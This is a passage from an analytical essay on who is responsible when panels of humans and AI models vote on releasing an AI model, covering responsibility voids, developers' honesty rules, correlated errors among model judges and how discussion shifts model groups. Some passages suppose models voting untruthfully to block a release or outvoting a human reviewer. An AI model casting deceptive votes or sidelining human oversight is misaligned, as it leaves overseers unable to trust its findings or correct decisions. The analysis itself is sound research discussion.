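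If Ann chooses first and the men follow in turn, Bob and Charles can each match her costume, so both are responsible for any disqualification. If the men choose first and Ann goes last, she can always match one of them, and neither man can guarantee a match beforehand, so only Ann is responsible. This second order avoids both a gap and diffusion, but some problems have no such order. In the clemency procedure without the bill, a refusal by whichever party acts first leaves a gap.

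Hiding information can also reduce diffusion. Naumov describes three self-driving cars that will collide only if all of them slow down or all keep their speed. If they choose openly in turn, the second and third cars can both prevent a crash. If the second car cannot see the first car's choice, only the third can prevent one. Similarly, if A and B on the release panel submit their honest ballots secretly and C then sees both, only C is responsible for the release. B casts the same ballot as before but is no longer responsible, because B didn't know which criterion A had failed. Awkwardly, this means an organisation can protect its reviewers from responsibility by telling them less.

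*Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) shows that when people act openly in turn, any procedure that never leaves more than one person responsible is an elected dictatorship, and with only two people, one of them is a dictator from the start. The paper's main example is a bill that Congress passes, the president vetoes, and Congress then fails to pass again. Both are responsible for the bill's failure, since the president could have signed it and Congress could have overridden the veto. Under the earlier Articles of Confederation there was no presidential veto, so only Congress was responsible.

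A majority vote by secret paper ballot, they note, avoids both diffusion and dictatorship. But with three or more voters, no voter can guarantee any result, so nobody is ever responsible for one.

Jiang and Naumov report that Braham and van Hees proved a similar trade-off for their own definition of responsibility: a panel voting on criteria can avoid both voids and fragmented responsibility only if one member dictates the decision. Responsibility is fragmented when different members are responsible for different features of the outcome.

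Diffusion is less clearly a fault. Naumov and Tao worry that people who share responsibility will blame each other or leave it to someone else to act, but these practical problems don't make anyone less responsible. If B and C could each have stopped a dangerous release, C's failure to act doesn't excuse B. Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, even treat having several responsible parties as a safeguard, at least when one of them may be unreliable.

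### Whether the test excuses too many people

Mohsen and Naumov give a simple counterexample to the strict test. Three people vote by paper ballot on whether to spare a cat's life, and all three vote to kill it. None of them could have saved the cat alone, so nobody is responsible under the test. Mohsen and Naumov think most people would hold all three responsible, and they point out that avoidability gives this result.

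Voting openly doesn't help. After two votes to kill, the third voter cannot save the cat, and neither of the first two could have guaranteed its survival. If the second voter had voted to spare the cat and the third to kill it, the third would have been responsible. An extra vote for the killing can therefore remove responsibility, and people who want to do harm together can avoid responsibility by forming a larger majority. List's objection to the excuse that a single vote made no difference applies here too, and it shows that the strict test is not a complete account of responsibility.

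A possible repair is to hold someone responsible for seeing to the harm, which means taking the step that removed the last chance of avoiding it. Shi proves that when people act openly in turn and the outcome was avoidable at the start, exactly one person always takes that step. If A and B approve everything on the release panel, B takes it, because B's ballot gives every criterion its second yes. But A cast an identical ballot, and it seems arbitrary to blame only B because B voted later.

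Shi also thinks that taking the last step isn't enough. She imagines a doctor who leaves a patient in danger for six days and then, on the seventh, gives a cure that is certain to work. The doctor brings about the recovery but hardly deserves praise, since the patient might have died at any time before then. Her definition therefore also requires that the person could guarantee the outcome from the start and kept that ability throughout. B could not guarantee the release before A voted, so the gap returns under this definition.

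Others apply the strict test to groups of people. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) describes an approach that holds a coalition responsible if it had the power to avoid the outcome and was aware of that power. Any two members of the release panel could have blocked the model by both failing it on the same criterion, even in a simultaneous vote. The members of a large majority could also have changed the result together. But such a coalition need not be organised, so it may not be a group agent. We would still have to work out what each member should have done.

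*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead divides responsibility using the Shapley value, a method from game theory. Each person's share is the average difference they make by joining a group, taken over every order in which people could join. If we divide the power to block a release this way, each of the three reviewers gets one third, because any two can block it and nobody can alone. But these shares measure influence, so a reviewer who fought the release would get the same share as one who wanted it.

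The strict test can also hold the wrong person responsible. Jiang and Naumov describe how Naumov's uncle braked at a yellow light and a lorry hit his car from behind. In their model, the lorry could no longer stop in time, but the uncle could have avoided the crash by driving on, so he alone is responsible. Most people would first ask whether the lorry had been following too closely. The model leaves this out because it begins at the yellow light. If it began a minute earlier, it would include the lorry driver's chance to prevent the crash by keeping a safe distance. A tree that begins with the release panel's vote also leaves out whoever chose the voting rule.

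Someone who can prevent an outcome in a model may also be unable to prevent it in practice. Naumov models a car in which a human driver and an autopilot can pass control back and forth, an example based on the death of Elaine Herzberg, the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving vehicle. If neither brakes, both are responsible under the strict test, because each could at some point have saved the pedestrian by braking. In the model, the driver can always brake when the autopilot hands back control. A real driver who gets control back moments before a collision may not have time to react, in which case the tree should not include braking as an option for the driver.

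## Whether AI models can bear responsibility for their votes

In Naumov's model of the self-driving car, the autopilot counts as responsible on the same terms as the human driver. His definition requires only that a participant could have prevented the outcome, and a program can meet that requirement. Duijf and Van De Putte's definition likewise compares ballots regardless of who or what cast them. But many people think it makes no sense to blame an autopilot, or a language model that votes on a release panel. If they are right, some of the theorems' guarantees fail.

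Duijf and Van De Putte's Theorem 6 shows that when an immune panel has an odd number of members, *n*, and uses simple majorities, at least (*n* + 1)/2 of them are always responsible. If *m* of the members are models that cannot be responsible for anything, at least (*n* + 1)/2 − *m* people are still responsible. At least one person is therefore responsible as long as people outnumber models.

Responsibility voids are no longer ruled out once models are in the majority. If all the models cast the same ballot and it produces the decision, their votes settle every criterion. If the people all cast the best possible ballots for avoiding that decision, nobody is responsible for it. A void can therefore occur on a release panel of one person and two models, but not on one with two people and one model.

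### Whether unpredictable machines leave a gap

A void on the panel matters more if people outside it are not always responsible for what the models do. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) quotes a 2004 argument by the philosopher Andreas Matthias that they are not. Traditionally, a machine's manufacturer or operator is responsible for what it does. Matthias thinks this no longer holds when a machine learns, because nobody can then predict its behaviour. He concludes that society must either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

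Other philosophers, including Daniel Tigard and Peter Königs, have questioned whether such gaps exist or matter much. The simplest reply to Matthias is that being unable to predict a machine is a poor excuse for giving it power. A company may not know how a model will judge a set of safeguards, but it is aware of this uncertainty and can decide how much the model's vote should count. List, who thinks gaps are possible, agrees that unpredictability alone does not clear manufacturers and operators of responsibility.

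List holds that people are answerable for an AI system's actions only if they played one of three roles: operating the system knowingly and freely, authorising its use (as an owner, provider or regulator might), or designing it. He compares designers to parents, who shape their children but are not normally responsible for what those children do as adults. The system might cause harm even if the people in all three roles do their jobs carefully.

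List uses Johannes Himmelreich's definition to say when this leaves a gap. There is a gap when something that can act but cannot be responsible does the harm, nobody else is fully responsible for it, and a normal human being who had done the same thing would have been. Because of the last condition, there is no gap if a model reads mixed evidence sensibly and wrongly passes the safeguards, since a careful human reviewer might have made the same mistake and had a good excuse.

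A gap therefore arises only when a model makes a mistake that would be careless in a person, and nobody was careless in choosing or supervising the model. If ordinary testing would have revealed the weakness, the company was at fault for not testing. A gap might remain if, for example, a model passes every reasonable test and then, on one occasion, overlooks a page of the file that any attentive reader would have noticed. Such cases can occur, but they are a much smaller class than "whatever a learning machine does".

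### Models as agents on the pattern of companies

List suggests that the model itself might be responsible. He thinks agency can run on different kinds of hardware: biological in people and animals, electronic in robots, and social in organised groups. On this view, a company is already an artificial intelligence, made of people and procedures instead of circuits. Anyone who accepts that a company can be responsible therefore has no reason in principle to rule out a machine. The comparison can also be used to support the opposite conclusion. List notes that Hakli and Mäkelä (2019) argue against the moral responsibility of both robots and groups.

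One difference between groups and AI models is that a group's views depend entirely on its members' views, even when the group disagrees with them, while a model's designers only influence its views causally. List has no counterpart of the aggregation theorems for AI, but he thinks he doesn't need one because nobody would suppose that a model's judgments are just its designers' judgments.

A model must still meet List's three conditions for responsibility, and in 2021 he judged that existing systems had not. Today's language models come closer in one respect. People can challenge their judgments and get reasons in reply, which Pettit calls being "conversable". It is harder to establish that the reasons a model gives are the ones that produced its vote. In its constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic says it wants Claude's visible reasoning to reflect the reasoning that drives its behaviour,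 and wants Claude to avoid being morally responsible for content whose risks clearly outweigh its benefits. These are aims, and a model does not become a moral agent because its developer addresses it as one.

List proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the systems are fit to be held responsible or human representatives take full responsibility for them. He describes two ways to build a system that can make moral decisions. Developers can program rules into it, which makes compliance easier to check, but nobody has managed to write down morality as a set of rules. Or they can train it on examples of good decisions, which may capture human judgment better but makes its reliability harder to verify beforehand.

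*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects to both halves of his proposal. It argues that requiring "moral" AI is too onerous, given the technical difficulties and the other ways of checking a system's quality. It also argues that an agreement to transfer responsibility can plausibly fill a responsibility gap only if it relies on group responsibility that is independently justified. The second objection is more serious for panels. A manager who signs as the representative of two model reviewers can agree to pay for their mistakes, but signing can't make the manager blameworthy for votes they had no power over.

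### Legal personhood

The law could also treat a model as a person, as it treats companies. List quotes a 2017 European Parliament report that recommended exploring a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, under which they would be responsible for making good any damage they cause. Companies could not do their work without some rights, and List thinks some future AI systems might need limited rights for the same reason.

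Pope Leo XIV (2026), in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, said on 30 October 2026 that machines are tools, not persons. He warned that giving them rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility and leaving injured people "to confront a faceless entity". He quoted his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, which holds that AI systems have no experiences and do not know from within what responsibility means. Leo was addressing a meeting organised by the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life and the Future of Life Institute. The participants included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark, according to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*.

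The argument that AI models can't bear responsibility because they feel nothing would also rule out holding companies responsible, since List says companies feel nothing either. The practical warning is stronger, and List shares part of it. He says nobody should escape the consequences of a harmful decision because "the algorithm did it", and he would require a responsible AI system to have assets, guarantees or insurance behind it.

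Insurance would compensate the victims, but it would not stop people from using the models to avoid responsibility. If the two models on a release panel were insured legal persons, the company could pay the premiums and blame the models for each bad release. Personhood would avoid Leo's objection only if victims could sue the models as well as everyone they can already sue. Even then, the models would probably add nothing that the company's own insurance could not provide.

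### Honesty rules and the votes a model may cast

The members' responsibility for the release depends on whether voting untruthfully was an eligible option. People disagree about this for human reviewers, but developers have published an answer for AI models.

Anthropic's constitution says that Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive anyone it's interacting with". This rules out even the white lies that many people tell about unwanted presents. Lying is not one of the constitution's absolute prohibitions, but Anthropic wants the rule against it to work much like one.

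OpenAI's rules also support this view. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI published *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced a new version of the document that describes how its models should behave. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists honesty and transparency among the five values, meaning that a model should be truthful about what it knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice. His *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* had listed "Do not lie" as a user-level rule in an earlier version, which means that explicit instructions could override it. OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026).

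Suppose models trained to follow such rules replace Reviewers A, B and C and have the same three doubts. Each could block the release by reporting a failure it doesn't believe in, but the rules forbid that. Pettit's excuse seems to fit these models even better than it fits people. Anthropic argues that Claude talks with so many people that a lie which seems right in one conversation can damage trust in all the others, and that its responses are more like policies than individual choices. Unlike a person who misleads one panel by voting tactically once, a model that voted tactically whenever it opposed a release would do so on every panel it served on, so no company could rely on its findings.

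But the models have an honest way to object if the panel lets its members abstain. Model B thinks the capabilities are low enough but opposes the release because of the safeguards. If B openly declines to vote on capabilities, that criterion gets only C's yes, one short of the two it needs, and the panel blocks the release. Abstaining on every criterion is never worse at preventing release than B's honest ballot, and is sometimes better, so by Duijf and Van De Putte's comparison B had a better ballot that did not involve lying. The same is true of a human reviewer. If every member did this, the panel would report no findings, though it would at least not report false ones.

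Anthropic's constitution for Claude appears to permit such a vote. Claude may keep its opinions to itself, and it may decline part of a task as a "transparent conscientious objector", which means making clear that it is declining. It could not pretend to be unsure about the capabilities, because the constitution also forbids creating false impressions and giving vague answers to avoid controversy.

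The developer of an automated panel might prevent abstentions by requiring each model to return exactly three yes-or-no answers and discarding anything else, including a warning against releasing the model under review. If the voting models were moral agents, they would have Pettit's excuse, and their vote would create a normative void. However, someone chose that answer format and chose models whose published rules discourage tactical voting. That person could work out from the voting rule alone that honest findings may lead to a release that none of the models would recommend. Matthias's excuse does not help that person, because nobody needs to predict a particular model's findings to see the problem.

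The company could even make tactical votes honest. The constitution's honesty rules apply to sincere assertions but not to performative ones, which both sides understand not to express the speaker's own view. If the company announced that "no" on any criterion means only "I want to stop this release", a model that trusts the safeguards could vote no on them without lying. The panel's votes would then no longer be findings on the criteria, and they would mislead the team that built the model if it took them for findings. But because the company could make this change, it partly controls which votes are eligible.

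OpenAI's account of who controls its models supports the same conclusion. As Newsroom America summarises it, OpenAI writes the Spec and trains models to respect its limits, developers direct applications within those limits, and users direct the work. These correspond roughly to List's roles of designing, authorising and operating a system. Honesty rules therefore restore Pettit's void only if models can be responsible and the panel gives them no honest way to object. If models can't be responsible, they need no excuse, and the rules are another known property of the equipment the company chose.

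### Two models and one person

Suppose the company replaces Reviewers A and B with models and keeps C, who is a person. Suppose also that every ballot is eligible but only people can be responsible. The panel releases the model in each of the following cases.

| The two models' votes | C's vote | Responsible under the avoidability test | Could C have blocked the release after seeing the models' votes? |
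|---|---|---|---|
| One fails capabilities only, the other fails safeguards only | Fails monitoring only | C | Yes |
| One passes everything, the other fails everything | Passes everything | C | Yes |
| Both pass everything | Passes everything | C | No |
| Both pass everything | Fails everything | Nobody | No |

In the last case, a void occurs on a panel that would be immune to voids if all its members were people. C cast the best possible ballot for avoiding release, and the two members who did not are models. The void occurs only because the models lack moral agency and the voting rule lets them outvote C. If three people had voted the same way, the two who passed everything would be responsible, and if C had held a veto, the release would not have happened. Whether the case also meets Himmelreich's definition of a gap depends on whether someone at the company is fully responsible for giving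 two models a majority.

Neither test supports assigning C the responsibility that the models can't bear. In the first case, C is responsible for failing to cast a better ballot, just as when A and B were people, because C had the same options and made the same choice. Adding the models' shares to C's would treat responsibility as a fixed amount that somebody has to bear, which List denies even for companies and their members.

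Holding the human reviewer responsible could also be unfair. List quotes Robert Sparrow, who objects to autonomous weapons on the grounds that if we hold the officer who orders their use responsible, we must accept that officers will sometimes be entirely responsible for actions they did not control. A lone human reviewer who casts one of three votes can similarly end up taking all of the blame.

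C can owe more care because the other two votes come from AI models. A reviewer with two competent human colleagues can reasonably leave some of the checking to them, because they will have to answer for it if they do it badly. C has no such colleagues, and so has more reason to read the parts of the file on which both models agree. If C had the time and access to check those parts but didn't, we can blame C more than we would have blamed the same reviewer on an all-human panel. This extra blame is for C's own carelessness, so it doesn't depend on transferring any responsibility from the models to C.

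Checking has little effect if the models can still outvote C. In the last case in the table, C found fault with everything and the panel released the model anyway. Leo said that decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force must remain under human oversight that is effective, informed and responsible. One vote in three is not effective oversight when both models vote the other way. Leo also described machines as tools, which makes the arrangement look even odder because people are not normally outvoted by the tools they use.

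The company may try to hold the panel as a whole responsible. The Institute for Ethics in AI's workshop agenda, *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025), lists a talk by David Storrs-Fox on this question, "Can a Mixed Human-AI Group Agent be Blameworthy?" The company is still a better candidate than the panel, and replacing two reviewers with models does not by itself excuse it. List argues that an organisation's responsibility depends on whether it can respond to moral reasons as a whole, however it does so. An executive who could have decided the release personally, but gave the decision to two models and C, is in the position of Naumov and Tao's dean, who remains responsible for whatever the committee decides.

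## How often panels of AI models produce decisions their members do not support

If three AI models made up the release panel, they could still release a model that none of them would release alone. How much this matters depends on how often their votes form the pattern that produces this result. *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) describes the problem's practical significance as unclear, even for human groups. For panels of models, we can calculate its likelihood under simple assumptions and then check those assumptions against studies of how model judges vote.

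### What chance alone would produce

Three reviewers voting on three criteria cast nine yes-or-no votes, which gives 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns. A criterion passes if at most one of A, B and C votes no, which happens in four of its eight patterns. All three criteria pass, and the panel releases the model, in 4³ = 64 patterns. A reviewer opposes the release if they voted no on at least one criterion.

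All three reviewers oppose the release only if each criterion has a different dissenter, which can happen in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways. If only one pair of reviewers can dissent, each criterion has either no dissenter or one member of the pair, which makes 27 combinations. In 15 of these, at least one of the pair never dissents, so both oppose the release in the other 12. There are three possible pairs, so exactly two reviewers oppose the release in 36 patterns. A majority therefore opposes 36 + 6 = 42 of the 64 releases.

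If every vote is an independent coin flip, a majority of reviewers opposes 66% of the panel's releases, and all three oppose 9%. Under this rule, the panel never blocks a model that a majority would release, because two reviewers who pass the model on every criterion give each criterion the two yes votes it needs.

Careful reviewers are not equally likely to vote yes and no, so suppose that each vote is independently a yes with probability 80%. All three reviewers then pass a criterion with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and it passes with one particular dissenter with probability 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.128, a quarter as much. If a unanimous pass has weight 1, a pass with a particular dissenter has weight ¼, and across the three criteria the voting patterns that lead to release have a total weight of (1 + ¾)³ = 343/64. The six patterns that everyone opposes have a weight of 6 × (¼)³ = 6/64, so everyone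 opposes 6/343 of releases, or 1.7%. Of the 42 patterns that a majority opposes, 18 contain two dissents and 24 contain three. Their combined weight is 18/16 + 24/64 = 96/64, so a majority opposes 96/343 of releases, or 28%.

As the number of independent reviewers grows, every criterion becomes almost certain to pass, provided that each reviewer is more likely than not to vote yes. The share of reviewers who support the release approaches *p*³, where *p* is the chance of a yes vote. If *p* is below about 79%, *p*³ is less than half, and a majority opposes almost every release. If *p* is higher, a majority almost never opposes a release. List proved general results of this kind in *The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions* (2005) and suggested that the paradox is likely under plausible conditions. Unanimous opposition becomes extremely rare on a large panel, because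 a single reviewer without doubts prevents it.

A release that a majority opposes can still be correct. *The doctrinal paradox* (2018) compares voting procedures using each member's competence, the probability of being right about a single criterion. If competence is 80% and the model meets all three criteria, the panel releases it 72% of the time under the criteria-based procedure and 52% of the time under a direct vote on release. A majority opposes release in all of the additional cases. If the model fails one criterion, the panel wrongly releases it 8.3% of the time under the criteria-based procedure and 4.5% of the time under a direct vote.

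### How alike the models' errors are

These figures assume that the reviewers vote independently. For all three to oppose a release that the panel approves, each must doubt a different criterion. Lone dissents are unusual if the reviewers tend to agree about each criterion. If one reviewer is stricter than the others about everything, that reviewer will have most of the doubts, and the other two will support the release.

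Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often model judges make the same mistakes. Nine models from seven families read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The main test had 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people, and Kohli counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with the most common human label. The average correlation between two models' errors, φ̄, was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes, where *k* is the number of judges:

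*n*_eff = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ̄) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18

The nine judges carried about as much information as two independent ones. At the same average correlation, adding more judges could not raise that equivalent above 2.6. All nine were wrong on the same 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, while a panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. On two other datasets, the best single judge was more accurate than the panel, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

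Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagree, so some of these errors may be defensible readings that the models share. The release panel is affected either way, because the models vote alike. People's errors overlapped less. By the same measure, human annotators on the three datasets cast the equivalent of 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, found similar overlap on tasks with known answers. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models, which had to approve or reject factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to trick questions. They assumed that a hidden score lies behind each vote, and estimated that these scores had an average correlation of about 0.6 between open-weight models from different families. Between repeated runs of the same model,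 the median correlation was 1.00, so taking the majority vote of three runs had almost no benefit.

Hidden scores correlate more strongly than the votes they produce. For judges who are right 80% of the time, a correlation of 0.6 between scores implies about 0.37 between votes, close to Kohli's figure. Li and Hai also show that adding judges cannot remove the errors they share. In their model, the panel's error rate approaches a limit of Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*)/√ρ) as judges are added, where *p* is each judge's accuracy, ρ is the correlation between scores and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *p* = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, that limit is about 14%, compared with an error rate of 20% for one judge.

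Both studies asked for one verdict per item. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) come closer to the release panel, because their judges assessed each piece of work against several criteria. They compared three language models with two "decision models", which are classifiers that return probabilities without writing text. They used 5,003 pairs of a submission and a criterion that people had already judged.

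Despite their different design, the two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, made errors similar to those of the language models. On the cases where Jev was most confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. For Decider, the figures were 87% and 48%. When the researchers combined the judges' verdicts by taking the median, no jury did significantly better than the best single judge, whichever decision model it included.

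To include correlations of this size in the release calculation, suppose that on each criterion there is a 39% chance that all three reviewers vote according to a single shared answer, and that otherwise they vote independently. The correlation between any two reviewers' votes is then 0.39. The table compares this panel with the independent cases and with a panel of specialists, who each vote yes 50% of the time on their own criterion and 95% of the time on the other two. The average chance of a yes vote is 80% in every case except the coin-flip one.

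| How the three reviewers vote | Releases that a majority opposes | Releases that all three oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Independent coin flips | 65.6% | 9.4% |
| Independent, 80% yes | 28.0% | 1.7% |
| 80% yes, correlation of 0.39 | 12.6% | 0.4% |
| Specialists, independent | 50.2% | 10.8% |

At the measured correlations, unanimous opposition would fall to about one release in 220, but a majority would still oppose one in eight. Specialisation makes unanimous opposition more likely because it spreads the doubts across the reviewers. A company that told one model to look for dangerous capabilities, another to attack the safeguards and a third to examine the monitoring would get more varied scrutiny, but would also recreate the conditions in the release table.

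Agreement among a panel's members can make responsibility voids more common. Under the safeguards rule, a void occurs about 6% of the time if three members each vote independently by coin flip. If the members are copies of one model that always cast the same ballot, the rate rises to 25%. The copies report no legal obstacle half of the time, and in half of those cases the safeguards don't match the hazard, so the panel rejects the model it is assessing with nobody responsible.

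This count assumes that the copies can be responsible and that they know nothing about one another's votes. If a copy knew that the others would vote as it did, it would know that its own ballot settled the result, and it could no longer be excused on the grounds that no ballot was reliably better.

### When a majority outvotes the judge who was right

Correlated judges still disagree sometimes, and a majority vote can then discard the correct answer. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) studied this in fact-checking. Three models read each claim with its evidence and judged whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, was insufficient or conflicted. The dataset labels the evidence as conflicting for 150 of the 285 claims, but the panel answered "supported" or "refuted" for 28 of those 150 (18.7%).

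Xu had all three votes for 27 of these errors. In 14, all three judges chose the same side. In the other 13, two judges chose a side and outvoted a third that had declined to choose one. Nearly half of the 27 errors therefore came from combining the votes, although with so few cases the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 66%. The labels are also uncertain, because nobody has independently checked the ones that mark evidence as conflicting.

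Xu then tried a rule under which one report of conflict is enough to stop the panel from picking a side.

| | Majority vote | One report of conflict suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting claims on which the panel picks a side | 18.7% | 10.0% |
| Conflicting claims that the panel reports as conflicting | 77.3% | 89.3% |
| One-sided claims that the panel gets right | 78.0% | 67.0% |

The rule nearly halves the error but lowers accuracy by 11 percentage points on claims where the evidence points one way. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) reports a similar pattern for panels that look for mistakes in models' written reasoning. On four panels of different models, majority voting caught between 38% and 63% of the mistakes. On the panel of frontier models, flagging a mistake whenever at least one juror objected caught 88%. Majority voting raised fewer false alarms than this single-objection rule on every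 panel.

Which rule is better depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. Li and Hai reduced the panels' average loss by about 16% by setting the number of approvals required according to that seriousness, instead of always using a majority. Most of the reduction came from weighing the mistakes this way, and a smaller part came from allowing for correlated errors. They also show that unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of quality than it appears if models' errors are more alike on bad cases than on good ones.

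None of these results measures the discursive dilemma. The fact-checking panel answered one question, and two of its members supported the answer it gave. But the dilemma in the release table requires one member to be outvoted in the same way on each of three criteria, with a different member outvoted each time. Like human reviewer C when two models pass everything, Xu's outvoted judge found the problem but lacked the votes to act on it.

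Theories of judgment aggregation usually assume that each member's own judgments are consistent, but Xu found that this does not always hold for AI models. In a separate conversation, Xu asked two of the newer judges whether the evidence pointed both ways. They answered yes for 66% and 62% of the conflicting claims on which they had picked a side. In another test, judges listed the evidence for and against each claim before giving a verdict. When the same two judges wrongly picked a side, they had listed evidence against it in about two thirds of cases. So a model's verdict may not follow from its own findings, and it can be unclear whether a panel should count the verdict or the findings as the model's view.

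### Panels that combine verdicts item by item

Some evaluations already use a form of the criteria-based procedure. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models interview simulated clients and write legal memos. Legal experts wrote 3,411 items about the questions a lawyer should ask and 3,348 about the issues the memo should resolve. Three AI models judge the work, and the benchmark uses the median of their verdicts. If one judge comes from the same company as the model under test, the benchmark excludes it and averages the other two verdicts.

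An advantage of the median, as Dietrich and List point out, is that one eccentric judge cannot move it far. For yes-or-no items it is a majority vote, so verdicts of 1, 1 and 0 become a full pass. If a memo has three items and each of three judges fails it on a different one, every judge would give it two out of three, but the panel gives it three out of three.

If the benchmark averaged the verdicts on each item instead, the memo would score two out of three. Averaging across judges first or across items first gives the same result, so the panel's score always falls within the range of its members' scores. This holds only if the final score is also an average, so it fails for Nehring's two investors, who multiply their averaged probabilities.

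In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), three AI models judge each assertion by majority vote. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's κ (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), ranged from 0.58 to 0.77. Much of their disagreement came from some judges being consistently stricter than others. This makes the release pattern less likely, because doubts are concentrated in the stricter judges rather than spread across the panel.

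Whether the judges see the criteria together or separately may also matter. Rao and Callison-Burch mainly presented one criterion at a time, because a judge who sees them all together may let an impression of one affect the others, which psychologists call a halo effect. Separate questions should make the findings more independent, which should also make it easier for judges to doubt different criteria.

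### How discussion changes the members' views

Developers also build panels whose models talk before they decide. Discussion can remove a disagreement, but it can also lead the group to a position that its members would not have taken alone. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) tested this with moral dilemmas and six models, since surpassed by newer ones. Each model first rated how acceptable it was to break a moral rule for the greater good, on a scale from 1 to 7. Two or three copies of the same model then discussed the dilemma for up to six rounds, trying to reach a shared judgment.

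In dilemmas about directly harming one person to help more people, all six models found the harm more acceptable in groups than alone. Discussion multiplied the odds of a higher acceptability rating by about 1.8 overall and by about 5.2 for Gemma 3, the largest effect. For GPT-4.1, the effect was statistically significant only in groups of three. Discussion had no significant effect on dilemmas about indirect harm, such as flipping a switch. Human groups also become more accepting of direct harm, apparently because they become more sensitive to consequences. The models' reasons varied, and some became more willing to break moral rules.

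Each group consisted of identical copies of one model, so the shift did not come from one member with different values persuading the rest. An automated panel could therefore approve something that its model would usually reject alone, even though every copy supports the decision by the end. Whether the members endorsed that decision depends on whether we count their views from before or after the discussion. There is a stronger case for counting the later views if the discussion supplied a good reason to change, and the earlier ones if the copies merely conformed to one another. Keshmirian and colleagues could not identify what in the discussions caused the shift, so we can't tell from their results which of these happened.

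In legal reasoning, discussion changed answers without improving them overall. Steging, van Leeuwen and Zbiegień (2026), in *Investigating Multi-Agent Deliberation in Law*, gave GPT-5-mini 1,250 yes-or-no questions, most of them legal. They compared a single answer with three kinds of discussion:

- Three copies answered, revised their answers twice after reading one another's, and then took a majority vote.
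- One copy argued for yes and another for no, and a third judged between them.
- One copy defended its answer against four critics, all played by a second copy.

Each method gave a different answer from the single model on about 7.5% to 10% of the questions. The changed answer was right in 52% of those cases for the voting copies, 47% for the courtroom and 43% for the critics. The four methods' average performance differed by no more than 1.5 points.

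Roughly half of the change came from asking the model again, not from discussion. On 250 questions about privacy policies, three copies that voted without discussion disagreed with the answer from a single run 8 times, compared with 15 times after two rounds of discussion. To measure how far discussion moves a group from its members' views, researchers would need to compare each copy's final answer with its own first answer, not with a separate run.

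*L-MAD* (2026), another study of legal reasoning, suggests that discussion helps models notice an exception in a law when a single model may stop at the main clause. But it also finds an advantage in letting models reason separately until they vote, because their disagreements then show when a question is too hard for them. That warning is lost if discussion has already led them all to the same answer.

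### The experiment that is missing

No published study seems to have counted how often a panel of models reaches a discursive dilemma. *Aggregate Disambiguation Systems* (2026) treats accuracy, dependence between judges and logical coherence as separate ways to assess a group decision. Studies of model panels mostly measure accuracy and dependence. Measuring coherence requires several linked questions about the same case, a fixed rule that connects them, and a record of every member's answers.

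An experiment could use a few thousand cases in which experts have settled whether each criterion is met. It would have four steps:

1. Ask every model about each criterion in a separate conversation, so that one answer cannot influence the next.
2. In another conversation, give the model the whole file and the decision rule, and ask for its verdict.
3. Combine the findings by majority, apply the rule, and count the decisions that a majority or all of the models oppose.
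4. Shuffle each model's complete ballots among cases with the same correct answers, and repeat the count.

The separate verdict in step 2 is necessary because, as Xu found, a model's verdict may not follow from its findings. Researchers should therefore report opposition based both on the verdict each model states and on the verdict its findings imply. The shuffle breaks the link between different models' answers to the same case but keeps each model's tendency to be strict or lenient. Comparing the counts with and without the shuffle would show how much the models' shared errors reduce how often the dilemma occurs.

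The sample has to be large because unanimous opposition is rare. At an 80% chance of yes and a correlation of 0.39, a thousand releases would include about 126 that a majority opposes, but only four or five that all three models oppose. Even if all three models opposed none of the thousand, the true rate of unanimous opposition could still be as high as 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

The same cases could go to panels made up of copies of one model, models from different families, or models with specialist instructions, with votes taken before and after discussion. Pipelines would need a different design because each model works on the previous model's output, so there are no parallel votes to compare.

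Researchers could get a first estimate without running new models. Studies that score work against a rubric, such as Rao and Callison-Burch's, already record each judge's verdict on each criterion. Applying a rule that work must meet every criterion to pass would show how often the panel passes work that every judge should have failed based on its own verdicts. It would not show whether the judges would have failed the work if asked for an overall verdict. With complete ballots from a new experiment, researchers could also try other decision functions, including the safeguards rule, and count the cases in which no member had a reliably better vote.

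## Who is responsible when companies build, approve and deploy AI systems

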